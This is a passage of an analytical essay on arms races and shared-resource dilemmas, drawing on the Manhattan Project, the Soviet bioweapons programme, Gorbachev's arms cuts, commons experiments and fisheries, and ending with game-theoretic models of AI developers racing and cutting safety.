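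That November, an American intelligence team in Strasbourg captured papers indicating that German physicists were far from building a bomb. When Rotblat heard that Germany had given up its project, he asked to leave the Manhattan Project, and he left on Christmas Eve. Historians usually call him the only scientist who resigned from it for reasons of conscience. The authorities asked him not to discuss his reasons with colleagues, who heard that he was leaving because he was worried about his wife in Poland.

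Work on the bomb continued at full speed after the Americans knew that Germany did not have one, which suggests that fear of a German bomb was not the only motive. The first test took place in July 1945, two months after Germany surrendered. In his 1985 essay *Leaving the Bomb Project*, Rotblat wrote that the most common reason his colleagues gave for staying was curiosity about whether the bomb would work. Others hoped that it would save American lives by ending the war with Japan, and some feared for their careers. The physicist Robert Wilson, who led a division at Los Alamos, later said he could not understand why he had not walked away when Germany was defeated, but that leaving was not something people were considering at the time.

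Rotblat recalled hearing General Leslie Groves, the project's military head, say at a dinner in March 1944 that the real purpose of the bomb was to subdue the Soviets. This is one man's memory of a conversation forty years earlier, but Groves made a similar statement in 1954, when he testified that he had regarded Russia as the enemy almost from the start.

This counts against a simple story of two sides trapped in a race, because one side had stopped and the other knew it. It supports the ambition diagnosis, if ambition includes scientific curiosity and a wish for an advantage over the Soviet Union. But the war with Japan also gave the United States a reason to finish the bomb that had nothing to do with a race, and a new security dilemma was beginning. The Danish physicist Niels Bohr foresaw a race with Moscow and in 1944 urged Roosevelt and Churchill to tell the Soviets about the project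 before the bomb was ready. They rejected the idea and agreed to have someone check that Bohr was not leaking secrets. Nobody can know whether Stalin, whose spies were already reporting on the project, would have responded well.

Rotblat's resignation also bears on whether better people would make a difference. He did what a conscientious person might do, and the project continued without him. If many of the leading physicists had left with him, they could have delayed it. But he had agreed to keep his reasons to himself, so colleagues who might have shared his doubts could not learn that he had left because of them.

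### A treaty without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans the development, production and stockpiling of germ weapons. The Soviet Union signed it and then greatly expanded its own programme. From the mid-1970s, much of the work took place in Biopreparat, a network of institutes that claimed to do civilian research. Tens of thousands of people worked on the programme, which prepared anthrax, plague and smallpox for use as weapons. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 64 people, and the government blamed the deaths on bad meat.

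The United States gave up its germ weapons in 1969 and then destroyed them, but many Soviet officials did not believe it. Ken Alibek, a senior Biopreparat scientist who later moved to America, wrote in his memoir *Biohazard* (1999) that he had assumed America had a secret programme. In December 1991 he toured the former American weapons sites with a Soviet delegation, found no sign of such a programme, and became convinced that he had been wrong.

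American intelligence may have encouraged the mistake. The former American diplomat Raymond Garthoff has argued that a double agent told Moscow that the United States was secretly continuing its germ weapons work, when it had actually given up the weapons.

American restraint would not have been very convincing even without this deception. President Nixon's advisers thought germ weapons had little military value for a country with nuclear missiles, so giving them up was a small sacrifice. The convention also had no inspectors, so neither side could check what the other was doing.

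Fear explains only part of the programme. Soviet leaders had nuclear missiles to deter an American germ attack. Their generals wanted weapons that no one else had, and some of their scientists wanted money. Soviet genetics had fallen far behind under Stalin, who backed the agronomist Trofim Lysenko in suppressing it. Yuri Ovchinnikov, an ambitious biochemist, helped persuade the leadership that the new molecular biology had military uses, which brought funds to his field. The decision to expand the programme fits the ambition diagnosis best. The coordination diagnosis better explains why people like Alibek went along with it for so long, and his change of mind suggests that earlier inspections might have won over at least some of them.

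### How a rival can earn trust

Saying "we only want security" doesn't reassure a rival, because an expansionist state would say it too. Kydd argued that a peaceful state can prove its intentions by doing something an expansionist would consider too great a sacrifice. He defined trust as a state's estimate of the chance that its rival would rather return cooperation than exploit it. States that want only security prefer to return cooperation, as in the assurance game, while expansionists prefer to exploit it, as in the prisoner's dilemma.

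Suppose a government thinks there is a 40% chance that its rival wants only security. That is below the 50% it needs in order to show restraint in the assurance game. The rival then makes a costly cut in its forces. The government believes that a rival who wants only security would make such a cut 80% of the time and an expansionist 20% of the time. Out of 100 rivals like this one:

- 40 want only security, and 32 of them make the cut.
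- 60 want to expand, and 12 of them make the cut.

So 44 rivals carry out the cut, and 32 of them (73%) want only security. The cut has therefore raised the government's estimate that its rival wants only security from 40% to 73%, well above the threshold. If the rival had not carried out the cut, the estimate would have fallen to 14%, because only 8 of the remaining 56 want only security.

The cut has to be one that most expansionists would refuse to make. If 60% of them were willing, 36 expansionists would make the cut along with the 32 others, and the estimate would reach only 47%. Scrapping obsolete weapons does little to persuade a rival because expansionists would do it too. When trust is very low, one cut may not be enough. Starting from 10%, one cut of the more convincing kind raises the estimate to 31% and a second raises it to 64%, provided the second is as hard for an expansionist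 as the first.

Even a 73% chance that the rival is peaceful may not be enough, because a peaceful rival may still arm if it does not trust the government. With these numbers, the government should hold back only if it thinks a peaceful rival is at least 69% likely to hold back too.

Kydd's model also explains why a peaceful state would accept a risk that an expansionist would not. *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma* (Yoder and Haynes, 2020) presents a version in which two states interact twice, first over something small and then over something large. In the second interaction, a state that wants only security gets 2 if both cooperate, 1 if it exploits the other, 0 if neither cooperates and −1 if the other exploits it. An expansionist has the same payoffs, except that it gets 2 for exploiting the other and 1 if both cooperate. In the first interaction, all payoffs are multiplied by a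 fraction *s*.

Suppose each state thinks there is a 20% chance that the other wants only security. An expansionist that cooperates in the small dealing gives up *s*, whatever the other does. In return it gets a 20% chance of fooling a peaceful state and taking 2 later, which is worth 0.4, so it will bluff only if *s* is below 0.4. A peaceful state that cooperates gains *s* if the other is peaceful and loses *s* if not, an expected loss of 0.6*s*. It also has a 20% chance of gaining 2 through later cooperation, so it will take the risk as long as *s* is below about 0.67. Between 0.4 and 0.67, only peaceful states cooperate, so two peaceful states can recognise each other.

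Such a range exists at any level of trust, and Kydd concluded that states seeking only security can reach cooperation "no matter how mistrustful they are to begin with". But distrust narrows the range. At 10% trust, *s* must be between 0.2 and 0.25, and a government that misjudges it slightly will either take too great a risk or prove nothing. Scholars known as offensive realists doubt that real governments ever find the right size of gesture.

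Yoder and Haynes tested Kydd's model in a laboratory. Players' gestures worked best when the first stakes were moderate, as he had predicted, but the effect was much weaker than in his model. Even after the most convincing gestures, players remained quite unsure about each other, and many pairs who would both have preferred to cooperate ended up competing. Low initial trust also did more damage than in the model. If governments are equally hard to convince, two peaceful ones could stay in a race long after one had made a gesture that should have reassured the other.

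Montgomery (2006), in *Breaking out of the Security Dilemma*, argues that states can reveal peaceful motives safely only when offensive and defensive weapons differ and neither attack nor defence has the advantage. When defence is much stronger, even ambitious states buy defensive weapons, so buying them is weak evidence of peaceful motives. A peaceful state then has to make a larger concession to stand out. One of his cases is the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev, who made large cuts in his army in the 1950s. Many American officials thought he was just moving men and money to factories and missiles.

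### Gorbachev's cuts

Mikhail Gorbachev, who became Soviet leader in 1985, was harder to dismiss. Under a treaty he signed with Ronald Reagan in 1987, the Soviet Union destroyed 1,846 medium- and shorter-range missiles and the United States 846. Inspectors from each country watched the other destroy its missiles. In December 1988 Gorbachev told the United Nations that he would cut his forces by 500,000 men without asking for anything in return. He would also withdraw six tank divisions, assault troops and river-crossing equipment from Eastern Europe, the forces an invasion of Western Europe would have needed most. The next year he let the communist governments of Eastern Europe fall, though he had enough troops there to save them.

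Gorbachev believed that the Soviet Union could not make itself safe by making the United States feel threatened, and that a Western attack was unlikely as long as he had nuclear weapons. He wanted to spend less on arms and more on reviving the economy. Kydd argues that his concessions changed Western minds because an expansionist leader would not have made them. Reagan, who had called the Soviet Union an "evil empire" in 1983, said in Moscow in May 1988 that he had been talking about "another time, another era".

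The Gorbachev case is the best evidence among the four that leaders matter. There was no government above the superpowers before or after 1985, and their nuclear arsenals were much the same when Gorbachev took over as under his predecessor. Yet he took risks that earlier Soviet leaders had refused to take. His 1988 cuts in particular did not depend on a treaty or on American restraint.

Gorbachev's circumstances differed somewhat from his predecessors'. The Soviet economy was in trouble, and the fall in oil prices in 1986 made matters worse. Schweller and William Wohlforth argued in *Power Test* (2000) that the decline of Soviet power explains much of the retreat, and that any Soviet leader would have come under pressure to cut back. But Gorbachev's colleagues could have saved money in other ways. They could have cut civilian spending, as North Korea's rulers have done, or kept Eastern Europe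 by force while building fewer missiles. Economic decline helps explain the timing of Gorbachev's retreat, but his own beliefs help explain why he retreated so far and so peacefully.

It is harder to say what made Gorbachev different. His foresight and concern for people outside his own country support the immaturity diagnosis, but he was also less interested than earlier Soviet leaders in spreading communism by force, which supports the ambition diagnosis. And his efforts might have failed if Reagan had been unwilling to change his mind, or if inspectors had been unable to confirm that the missiles were gone.

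Gorbachev showed less restraint with germ weapons. According to Alibek, he approved a five-year plan that funded the programme generously, and he learned about parts of the work from a colleague's memorandum in May 1990 at the latest. Some of the work was still going on when he lost power at the end of 1991. He could keep breaking the germ weapons convention without losing the trust his other cuts had earned because the convention, unlike the missile treaty, did not let foreign inspectors in.

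## Shared resources: better people or better rules

Researchers can separate the effects of people and rules more easily in fisheries, forests and pastures than in arms races, where the leaders, the weapons and the economy all change at once. There are thousands of these shared resources, so researchers can compare different people under the same rules and similar people under different rules. They can also recreate the problem of sharing a resource in a laboratory, using real money.

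### Cooperators who give up

Fischbacher and Gächter (2010), in *Social Preferences, Beliefs, and the Dynamics of Free Riding*, had 140 students in Zurich play a standard public goods game. Each member of a group of four received 20 tokens to keep or put into a shared project. For every token put in, each of the four received 0.4 tokens, so the group received 1.6 in total but the giver ended up 0.6 worse off. Each member finished with 32 tokens if all four gave everything, and with 20 if nobody gave anything.

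The students filled in a table showing how much they would give for every possible average contribution by the others. Some of their earnings depended on it, so they had a reason to answer honestly. Of the students, 55% were conditional cooperators, who gave more when the others gave more. Another 23% gave nothing whatever the others did, 12% gave more as the others' contributions rose to a certain point and less beyond it, and the remaining 10% fitted no pattern. The same students played ten ordinary rounds, with new partners each time. Contributions started at about 8 tokens and fell by about 0.6 a round, ending near 2.

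Fischbacher and Gächter's simulations suggest that contributions would have fallen even without the free riders. When others gave 10 tokens, the average student gave about 5. If everyone responds like this and expects the others to repeat what they gave in the last round, contributions fall from 8 to 4.4, then 2.8, then 2.1. The real decline was slower, because students changed their expectations gradually and gave somewhat more than their tables indicated. When the simulated players matched each other exactly, contributions stayed at 8.

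This partly supports the immaturity diagnosis, since a mild bias in one's own favour was enough to ruin cooperation. But students without that bias would only have kept contributing 8 tokens each, which leaves everyone with 24.8 instead of 32. To do better, they would have had to expect larger contributions from one another. That part of the loss is a coordination failure in the narrow sense, and it would remain even among scrupulously fair people.

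The mix of types has held up well. Christian Thöni and Stefan Volk pooled 17 replications in 2018 and found that about three fifths of players were conditional cooperators and one fifth were free riders. What the tables measure is less certain. Maxwell Burton-Chellew and two colleagues reported in 2016 that people fell into much the same types when they knew they were playing with computers, which can't benefit from anyone's kindness. Some apparent cooperators may therefore have misunderstood the game, although Fischbacher and Gächter required everyone to answer ten questions about it correctly before starting. Fischbacher and Gächter's students were also strangers who could not talk to each other and earned about $30 each.

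### Patient fishers

In *A field study on cooperativeness and impatience*, Fehr and Leibbrandt (2011) asked whether people who cooperate in an experiment also treat a real resource better. They studied Brazilian fishers who lived mainly off fishing grounds open to anyone. The fishers played a public goods game and took part in a separate experiment that measured their patience. The researchers then looked at how they fished, including the mesh size of their nets. A wider mesh reduces today's catch but lets young fish escape and grow.

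More cooperative fishers exploited the grounds less, as did more patient ones. Patience did not predict how much a fisher gave in the public goods game, which would be expected because nothing in the game carried over to a later date. The lack of a link also makes it less likely that both tests simply identified people who wanted to please the researchers.

This is good evidence for the immaturity diagnosis, since the fishers all had the same open access and the better-natured ones did less damage. But it is only a correlation, and poverty could both make a man impatient and force him to use a finer net. Also, a young fish that escapes one net may swim into the next, so a few considerate fishers can make sacrifices without leaving any more fish in the water.

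Circumstances can also shape character. In *Ode to the sea*, Gneezy, Leibbrandt and List (2014) compared two neighbouring fishing communities in Brazil. One fishes at sea, where the men have to work in teams, and the other on a lake, where each man can fish alone. The sea fishers trusted each other more and cooperated more in experiments. With only two communities to compare, something other than teamwork may explain the difference. But if teamwork is the reason, fishers' cooperativeness depends partly on how they work, and a programme to increase it might achieve more by changing how they fish than by lecturing them.

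### Ethiopia's forest groups

Evidence from Ethiopia links people's character to the condition of the resource. Cattle in the Bale Mountains were eating the young trees, and the area was losing about 3 percent of its forest each year. In 2000 the regional government, with German support, started dividing the forest into blocks and giving each one to a group of local users as common property. Foresters count the young trees every few years, and a group with fewer trees pays a higher rent. But the whole group pays the rent, so each member still gains by letting his own cattle into the forest.

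Devesh Rustagi, Stefanie Engel and Michael Kosfeld studied 49 of these groups in *Conditional Cooperation and Costly Monitoring Explain Success in Forest Commons Management* (2010). They had 679 members play a public goods game, and surveyed how much time people spent patrolling the forest. The share of conditional cooperators varied widely between groups. Groups with a larger share had more young trees, and an important reason seemed to be that the cooperators patrolled, unpaid, to stop others from cheating.

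A later working paper, Rustagi's *The Interdependence of Formal Rules and Civic Capital in Commons Management*, changes the picture. Rustagi noticed that only 46% of the groups had a written ban on grazing, which lasted between two and five months a year. The others allowed it all year. He then separated the effect of the ban from the effect of having cooperative members:

| | No grazing ban | Grazing ban |
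|---|---|---|
| **Few conditional cooperators** | Poor results | No better, and perhaps slightly worse |
| **Many conditional cooperators** | No clear improvement | Many more young trees |

The groups averaged 67 young trees per hectare, ranging from 13 to more than 165. An increase of one standard deviation in Rustagi's measure of the combination was associated with 24 more trees per hectare. He attributes this to cooperators doing more when they have a rule to enforce. Cooperators in groups with a ban spent twice as much time monitoring the forest as those in groups without one, and were nearly certain that anyone who damaged it would be punished. If a group has a ban but few cooperators, nobody enforces it.

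Nobody assigned the bans or the cooperators at random, so the groups that had both may have been better at managing forests for some other reason. Rustagi's best check relies on what cattle eat. Cattle eat young broadleaf trees, especially *Hagenia abyssinica*, but avoid conifers. The combination of cooperators and a ban was associated with many more young *Hagenia* trees, but with no clear difference in the number of conifers. A group that was simply more competent, or had better soil, should have had more of both. Rustagi found similar results when he compared neighbouring blocks and when the trees were counted again seven years later. Still, a few dozen groups is a small sample for estimating how two causes combine.

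The earlier two-part test allowed for cases in which either better people or better incentives would be enough to save the resource. In these forests, it seems that neither would have been enough alone. A researcher who varied only the people or only the rules might therefore have concluded that the factor they varied doesn't matter.

The two causes may also have a common origin. *Market Exposure, Civic Values, and Rules* (Rustagi, 2023) found that Ethiopian groups far from a market had weaker civic values and made fewer rules. The groups did not control where the markets were, so the distance probably affected the people rather than the reverse.

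### Talk and fines

In *Covenants with and without a Sword*, Ostrom, Walker and Gardner (1992) studied the same kind of people while changing what they could do. They put American students in groups of eight and gave each student tokens to invest every round. Students could put a token in a safe investment, which earned 5 cents, or in a shared resource, which paid less per token as the group invested more. The group did best with 36 tokens in the shared resource. Each of those tokens earned 14 cents, and the group gained 324 cents more than the safe investment would have paid. Selfish players would be expected to keep investing in the shared resource until it held 64 tokens. Each token would then earn 7 cents, and the extra gain would fall to 128 cents, or 40% of the maximum.

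Students who had plenty of tokens and no way to communicate did even worse than that. Other groups could talk, pay a fee to fine another player, or do both.

| What players could do | Share of the possible gain | Share left after fees and fines |
|---|---|---|
| Neither talk nor fine | 21% | 21% |
| Talk once | 55% | 55% |
| Talk repeatedly | 73% | 73% |
| Fine each other without talking | 37% | 9% |
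| Talk once, then choose to have fines | 93% | 90% |

These small rule changes made very large differences, even though the students were no more mature in one row than in another. The coordination diagnosis predicts this. But talking did not alter the payoffs, so a selfish student would still have broken a promise at least in the last round, when the others could no longer respond. Talking probably worked because most students kept their word and expected others to do the same. The new rules therefore relied on a degree of honesty that the students already had.

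Each row is based on only a few groups. The groups in the last row chose to have fines, so they may have been more cooperative to begin with. If so, the groups that talked and then rejected fines should have been less cooperative than average. But they reached 56%, about the same as groups that never had the option, so this bias was probably small, though very few groups rejected fines.

The 9% figure may make fines look worse than they are. Players who cannot agree on a plan tend to fine too much, and in a short game they have little time to benefit from the fines they pay for. In 2008, Simon Gächter, Elke Renner and Martin Sefton had groups play for fifty rounds and found that groups that could punish eventually earned more than those that could not. That same year, Benedikt Herrmann, Christian Thöni and Gächter compared 16 cities. Players in Boston and Copenhagen mostly punished people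 who gave too little, while players in Athens and Muscat often punished generous players as well, and there the power to punish did much less good. Since the game was the same in every city, the difference must have come from the players.

Fines have also failed outside the laboratory. Noussair, van Soest and Stoop (2011), in *Punishment, Reward, and Cooperation in a Framed Field Experiment*, ran a similar game with anglers at a Dutch fishing pond, where cooperating meant catching fewer fish. The anglers mostly punished the right people, but cooperation did not increase. *What Buckets of Beans Can Tell Us About Fishery Co-Management*, from the Feed the Future Innovation Lab for Assets and Market Access, describes a game in Tanzania in which groups of five fishers used spoons to scoop beans (the fish) out of bins (the water). In most cases, regulations and the threat of punishment led the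 stock to collapse.

An outside rule may weaken people's own reasons for restraint without being strict enough to replace them. In a 2000 study in rural Colombia by Juan Camilo Cárdenas and two colleagues, villagers who faced a weakly enforced quota became more selfish over time and did worse than villagers who could simply talk to one another.

Janssen, Lee and Tyson, in *The effect of constrained communication and limited information*, cite experiments in which communication helped less when players knew less about the resource and about each other's behaviour. They think a likely reason is conditional cooperators, people who are willing to hold back if others do. Such people need to see others holding back, and a promise means less when nobody can check it.

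### Dividing the catch

The largest comparison of rules, *Can Catch Shares Prevent Fisheries Collapse?* (Costello, Gaines and Lynham, 2008), examined 11,135 fisheries between 1950 and 2003, covering most of the world's commercial fishing. Many governments had tried to protect fish by limiting the total catch. Under such a limit, each crew still wants to catch as much as it can before the fleet reaches the total, so crews buy faster boats and lobby for a higher limit. A catch share instead gives each fisher a fixed percentage of the total, which he can usually sell. He no longer needs to hurry, and his share becomes more valuable if the fish recover.

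Alaska's halibut fishery shows how much a change in rules can alter the same people's behaviour. By the early 1990s, crews were catching almost the whole year's allowance in two or three openings of about a day each, often in dangerous weather. Catch shares began in 1995, and the season now lasts about eight months.

By 2003, 121 of the fisheries had catch shares. Costello and colleagues counted a fishery as collapsed if its catch was below a tenth of its highest on record. About 27% of the world's fisheries met this definition in 2003, and the rate was about half as high among those with catch shares as among the others. Governments might have introduced catch shares mainly where the fish were already doing well, so the researchers also compared each fishery with similar ones and with its own past. They found that each year under catch shares lowered the chance of collapse by about half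 a percentage point, enough to offset the rising rate of collapse elsewhere. They estimated that only 9% of fisheries would have been collapsed by 2003 if all of them had switched to catch shares in 1970.

The size of the catch is a poor measure of how many fish there are. A strict quota can reduce the catch so much that a healthy fishery looks like a collapsed one, and better equipment can keep the catch high while the fish run out. Later studies used direct estimates of fish stocks where they could. Cindy Chu looked at 20 stocks in 2009 and found that 12 had grown after catch shares were introduced, while the other eight had continued to decline.

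In 2012, Michael Melnychuk and colleagues analyzed data on 345 fish stocks. Fishers were taking too much from 9% of the stocks under catch shares and from 13% of those that had only a limit on the fleet's total catch. They were taking too much from 41% of the stocks where governments restricted only fishing effort, for example by limiting days at sea. So most of the benefit seems to come from the overall limit and the ability to enforce it. Melnychuk's team found no evidence that either catch shares or fleet-wide limits had increased the amount of fish in the sea. There is better evidence that catch shares slow the race to fish. In 2017, Anna Birkenbach, David Kaczan and Martin Smith compared 39 American fisheries that had catch shares with similar ones that didn't, and found that catch shares made the season longer.

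These results favour the coordination diagnosis, but stopping a race doesn't always save the resource. A fleet that no longer races can still catch too many fish if the government sets the limit too high.

Someone also has to decide who gets the shares. Iceland gave them free to owners of boats that had fished in the early 1980s. Newcomers had to buy or rent shares from those owners. In 2007 the United Nations Human Rights Committee upheld a complaint by two fishermen that this was discriminatory. Catch shares can make a fishery as a whole better off while leaving some of its people worse off than they were in the race to catch fish.

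### How villages kept their pastures

Elinor Ostrom challenged Hardin by collecting cases in which users had looked after a shared resource, sometimes for centuries, without a government or private owner taking it over. In the Swiss village of Törbel, a rule from 1517 forbids anyone to send more cows to the common pasture in summer than he can feed through the winter. This limits each herd by the hay its owner can grow on his own land, and any villager can judge whether a neighbour is breaking the rule.

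Ostrom's *Reflections on the Commons* describes about a hundred fishers in Alanya, Turkey, who worked the same coast and by the early 1970s were fighting over the best spots. After years of experimenting, they began listing the spots and drawing lots for them each September. Every day each boat moves one spot east, and after January the boats move back west, so everyone gets the same chance at the good spots. A fisher who takes the wrong spot will meet the person whose turn it is, who has good reason to arrive early.

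Ostrom also studied failures, including other Turkish fisheries where the fishers never managed to agree. In *Governing the Commons* (1990) she listed eight features that the lasting arrangements tended to have:

- Everyone knows who may use the resource and where it ends.
- The rules suit local conditions, and those who benefit more contribute more.
- Most users can take part in changing the rules.
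- The monitors are users themselves or answer to them.
- Penalties start small and increase for repeat offenders.
- Users can settle disputes quickly and cheaply.
- The government accepts the users' right to make rules.
- Large systems consist of smaller ones, each with its own organisation.

Michael Cox and two colleagues reviewed 91 later studies in 2010 and found good support for most of the eight features. But these were mainly case studies, and a researcher who knows that a village succeeded may find it easier to see the features there. Seminar's *Governing the commons* uses examples from India to show why it matters that the government accepts a village's rules. A polluting company that doesn't like the rules only has to persuade the government to override them.

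Most of these features describe the situation and would work for people of any character. But in *Reformulating the Commons* Ostrom also asked when users are likely to organise. They need a resource that they can observe fairly well and that is not already beyond saving. It also helps if they care about the future, trust each other to keep promises and have some experience of organising. Patience and trustworthiness are the traits people lack, according to the immaturity diagnosis. Experience of organising together is closer to collective maturity.

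### Somebody has to stand guard

A rule that protects a pasture is itself a kind of shared resource, and each herder would prefer that someone else count the cows to enforce it. Social scientists call this the second-order free-rider problem. Fining herders who refuse to help doesn't solve the problem, because someone then has to enforce the fine too.

Communities have found several ways to make guarding a shared resource easier. In Alanya, a fisher monitors the others just by going to work. Some Alpine villages set a date for cutting timber, stack the wood in roughly equal piles and distribute the piles by lot. Janssen and colleagues point out that the set date makes enforcement easy, because anyone seen cutting at another time is breaking the rule. When guarding takes almost no effort, even selfish people may do it.

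Törbel let the official who caught offenders keep half of each fine. This gives even a selfish guard a reason to patrol, but only while enough herders cheat. Suppose he values the time and effort of a patrol at 3, and his half of a fine is 6. He will go out as long as he expects to catch at least one offender for every two patrols. If the herders become more honest than that, he stays at home, and cheating becomes safe again. A village that relies entirely on such a guard will therefore always have some cheats. It could pay him a salary instead, but then it would have to collect the money and check that he was patrolling.

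The other solution is to have some people who will stand guard even at a loss to themselves. Rustagi's conditional cooperators do this, probably because they resent seeing others profit from their restraint. That resentment isn't especially noble, and it overlaps with the "sucker effect" that can make people refuse to contribute. The same temperament can therefore speed up the ruin of a forest or help protect it, depending on whether there is a rule. A conditional cooperator who sees cattle in the forest may bring his own if there is no rule against it, but if there is one, he can report the owner.

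Character matters most, then, in creating and enforcing the rules. Once a rule is reliably enforced, most people will follow it out of self-interest, and a village needs only enough public-spirited members to keep the system going. The number depends on the rule. A rota of fishing spots may need no willing guards, but a grazing ban across miles of mountain forest needs many.

Guards also become more important as the resource gets larger. Fishers cannot see whether those in another country are keeping an agreement, and cannot shame them as they would a neighbour for breaking it. Governments must then do the monitoring, and each would prefer that the others pay for it.

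### Is climate change a tragedy of the commons?

Many people treat climate change as the largest example of this problem, with each country hoping that the others will cut their emissions. In *Prisoners of the Wrong Dilemma*, Aklin and Mildenberger (2020) argue that the evidence for this view is weak relative to its influence. They see climate politics mainly as a fight within countries, between people who would gain from climate policies and people who would lose. A coal company and its workers oppose a carbon tax because it threatens their income, and would oppose it just as much if every other country had one.

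In *what if climate change isn't a tragedy of the commons?*, the civic studies scholar Peter Levine called the implications of Aklin and Mildenberger's argument "profound." If they are right, the same opponents at home would try to stop their government from signing even a perfectly enforceable treaty.

Aklin and Mildenberger's main evidence is that governments often adopt climate policies regardless of what other countries do, and with or without a treaty that deals with free riding. In 2001 the United States abandoned the Kyoto Protocol, the first treaty with binding limits on emissions. The European Union and Japan still ratified it the next year, and the EU opened a market in emission permits in 2005. The best-known evidence on the other side is a 1997 resolution, passed by the US Senate 95 to 0, which opposed any treaty that did not also require developing countries to limit their emissions.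 The resolution is consistent with a refusal to be exploited by free riders, but American coal companies and trade unions had lobbied for it, and fairness may have been the most respectable argument available to them. Aklin and Mildenberger say that the two theories often predict the same events, so an event that fits one theory does not show that the other is wrong.

Amanda Kennard and Keith Schnakenberg replied in 2023 that the theory of collective action never predicted that countries would copy one another. Each of the ten herders gains by adding an animal whatever the others do, so they could ignore one another's herds and still have a collective action problem. The theory also allows for a country to act on its own, but predicts that each country will do too little.

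Suppose a tonne of carbon dioxide does $100 of damage around the world, of which $10 falls on the country that emits it. A government that cared only about its own citizens would make every cut that cost less than $10 a tonne, whatever other governments did. Because of free riding, it would not make cuts costing between $10 and $100, although the world would gain from them. If a country also fails to make a cut costing $6, free riding cannot be the reason, because the cut would pay for itself at home. A more likely reason is that the $6 falls on people in one mining region, who fight the cut, while the $10 benefit is spread so thinly across the population that few people notice it.

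So both sides can be right about different cuts. Kennard and Schnakenberg's reply defends the theory well, but it doesn't show how much of the world's inaction the theory explains. Surveys of voters don't settle the question either. Michael Bechtel, Kenneth Scheve and Elisabeth van Lieshout found in 2022 that people support costly climate policies more when other countries take part, as conditional cooperators would. But Liam Beiser-McGrath and Thomas Bernauer found in 2019 that Americans and Chinese mostly kept supporting the Paris climate agreement when they learned that other countries were failing to keep it.

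Fuel subsidies are the clearest support for Aklin and Mildenberger's argument. According to the International Energy Agency, governments spent more than $1 trillion in 2022 to keep fossil energy cheap for consumers. Fear of angry motorists can explain why so many governments keep paying, but free riding can't, because a government that ended its subsidy would save money even if no other country did the same.

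## Models and experiments on the AI race

Researchers can compare thousands of fisheries, but there is only one AI race, and they can't rerun it with different people or rules. Most work on its incentives therefore uses mathematical models, and in a few experiments people or computer programs play AI developers. All three diagnoses depend on whether the race is a prisoner's dilemma, an assurance game or a deadlock, which this work can help to determine.

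### The careful lab's argument

The careful AI company described earlier cares only about preventing a catastrophe, but fears what a careless rival would do if it stopped. The table gives invented figures for such a company's estimates of the risk.

| | The rival restrains | The rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **The lab restrains** | 2% | 25% |
| **The lab races** | 10% | 20% |

If the rival restrains, the lab should restrain too, since racing would raise the risk from 2% to 10%. If the rival races, the lab should race too, because it might develop the technology first and handle it better, which lowers the risk from 25% to 20%. An altruist with these beliefs is therefore in an assurance game. If *p* is the chance that the rival restrains, the risk is 25 − 23*p* percent when the lab restrains and 20 − 10*p* percent when it races. Restraint is safer if *p* is above 5/13, or about 38%.

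As the coordination diagnosis predicts, a lab that trusts its rival less than that will race, and caring more about the world would not change its choice, because it is already choosing the lower risk.

But two labs might both hold the beliefs in the table, each seeing the other as the careless rival, and they can't both be right. Perhaps they are equally careful, and the true risk if either one races alone is 17.5%, halfway between 10% and 25%. Then neither has a good reason to race, because holding back would lower the risk from 20% to 17.5% even if the other raced. They race only because each overrates itself. Overconfidence of this kind could count as immaturity, but an outsider who inspected both labs could correct it by telling them how they compare, without the labs having to become humbler.

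Even a lab that really is more careful may gain less from racing than it thinks. *Against racing to AGI* points out that testing a system for danger is of little use to a developer under too much pressure to stop when the test goes badly. Racing also leaves less time to study each generation of AI before the next one arrives. Rivals may steal the leader's model or train their own on its outputs, in which case the careful lab's progress speeds up the careless one. Good engineering also doesn't prevent some of the dangers, such as a government starting a war to stop another country from getting ahead. In the table, the case for racing against a careless rival rests on a difference of 5 percentage points. If these effects add more than that to the 20%, the lab should hold back even when its rival doesn't.

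### Cutting safety to win

*Racing to the Precipice* (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, presents an early mathematical model of the race. As *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) describes it, each team has a level of capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1, which determines how likely it is to avoid a disaster. Safety slows a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety. The team with the highest score wins, but if there is a disaster, every team gets nothing.

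For example, one team might have a capability of 0.9 and another 0.6. If both choose full safety, their scores are −0.1 and −0.4, and the stronger team wins with no risk of disaster. The weaker team can overtake it by cutting its own safety to just below 0.7. It would then win with a risk of disaster slightly above 30%. If second place is worth nothing, an almost 70% chance of winning safely is better than no chance of winning. The stronger team can anticipate this, so it has a reason to cut its own safety first.

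The temptation to cut safety is weaker if coming second is nearly as good as winning. It also depends on what the teams know, since the weaker team can work out exactly how much safety to sacrifice only because it knows how far behind it is. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* notes that knowing too much about a rival's progress makes a catastrophe more likely in this model.

### When firms can respond to each other

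The teams in that model choose once and can't react to what the others do. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, let two firms change their speed at any time. Their model has four main parts:

- Each firm chooses a speed between 0, a pause, and 1, racing as fast as it can. Its capability is the sum of its progress so far.
- Safety advances at a fixed rate *g*, somewhere between 0 and 1. One can think of it as the level of capability that people know how to handle.
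- While both firms stay at or below the safety level, there is no danger. Once either goes above it, a disaster can happen at any moment and would end both firms' profits for good.
- A firm's profits grow with its own capability at a rate *α* and shrink as its rival's capability grows, at a lower rate *β*.

The firms can avoid all risk by pacing, which here means advancing along the safety level at speed *g*. They are purely selfish and discount future profits at rate *r*.

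To see what is at stake, take *α* = 0.5, *β* = 0.3, *g* = 0.5 and *r* = 0.3, with time in years. Let the hazard, the rate at which disasters happen, be a constant *h* whenever a firm is above the safety level. If both firms race, each firm's profits grow at 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.2 a year. If both pace, they move at half the speed and their profits grow at 0.1. As a multiple of its present yearly profit, a firm's future is then worth

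- 1/(0.3 − 0.1) = 5 if both pace, and
- 1/(0.3 − 0.2 + *h*) = 1/(0.1 + *h*) if both race.

Both firms do equally well racing together or pacing together when *h* is 0.1, which means a chance of disaster of about 10% in the first year. When *h* is higher, both do better pacing together.

This only compares the firms' joint outcomes, and firms that would both gain by pacing may still race. Fudenberg and Koh worked out which behaviour is an equilibrium when firms base their choices on the present state of the race. The answer depends on two cut-offs, (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*) and (1 − *g*)*α*, which are 0.1 and 0.25 with these figures:

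- **Below 0.1,** racing is an equilibrium and permanent joint pacing is not.
- **From 0.1 to 0.25,** both are equilibria.
- **Above 0.25,** pacing is an equilibrium and constant racing is not.

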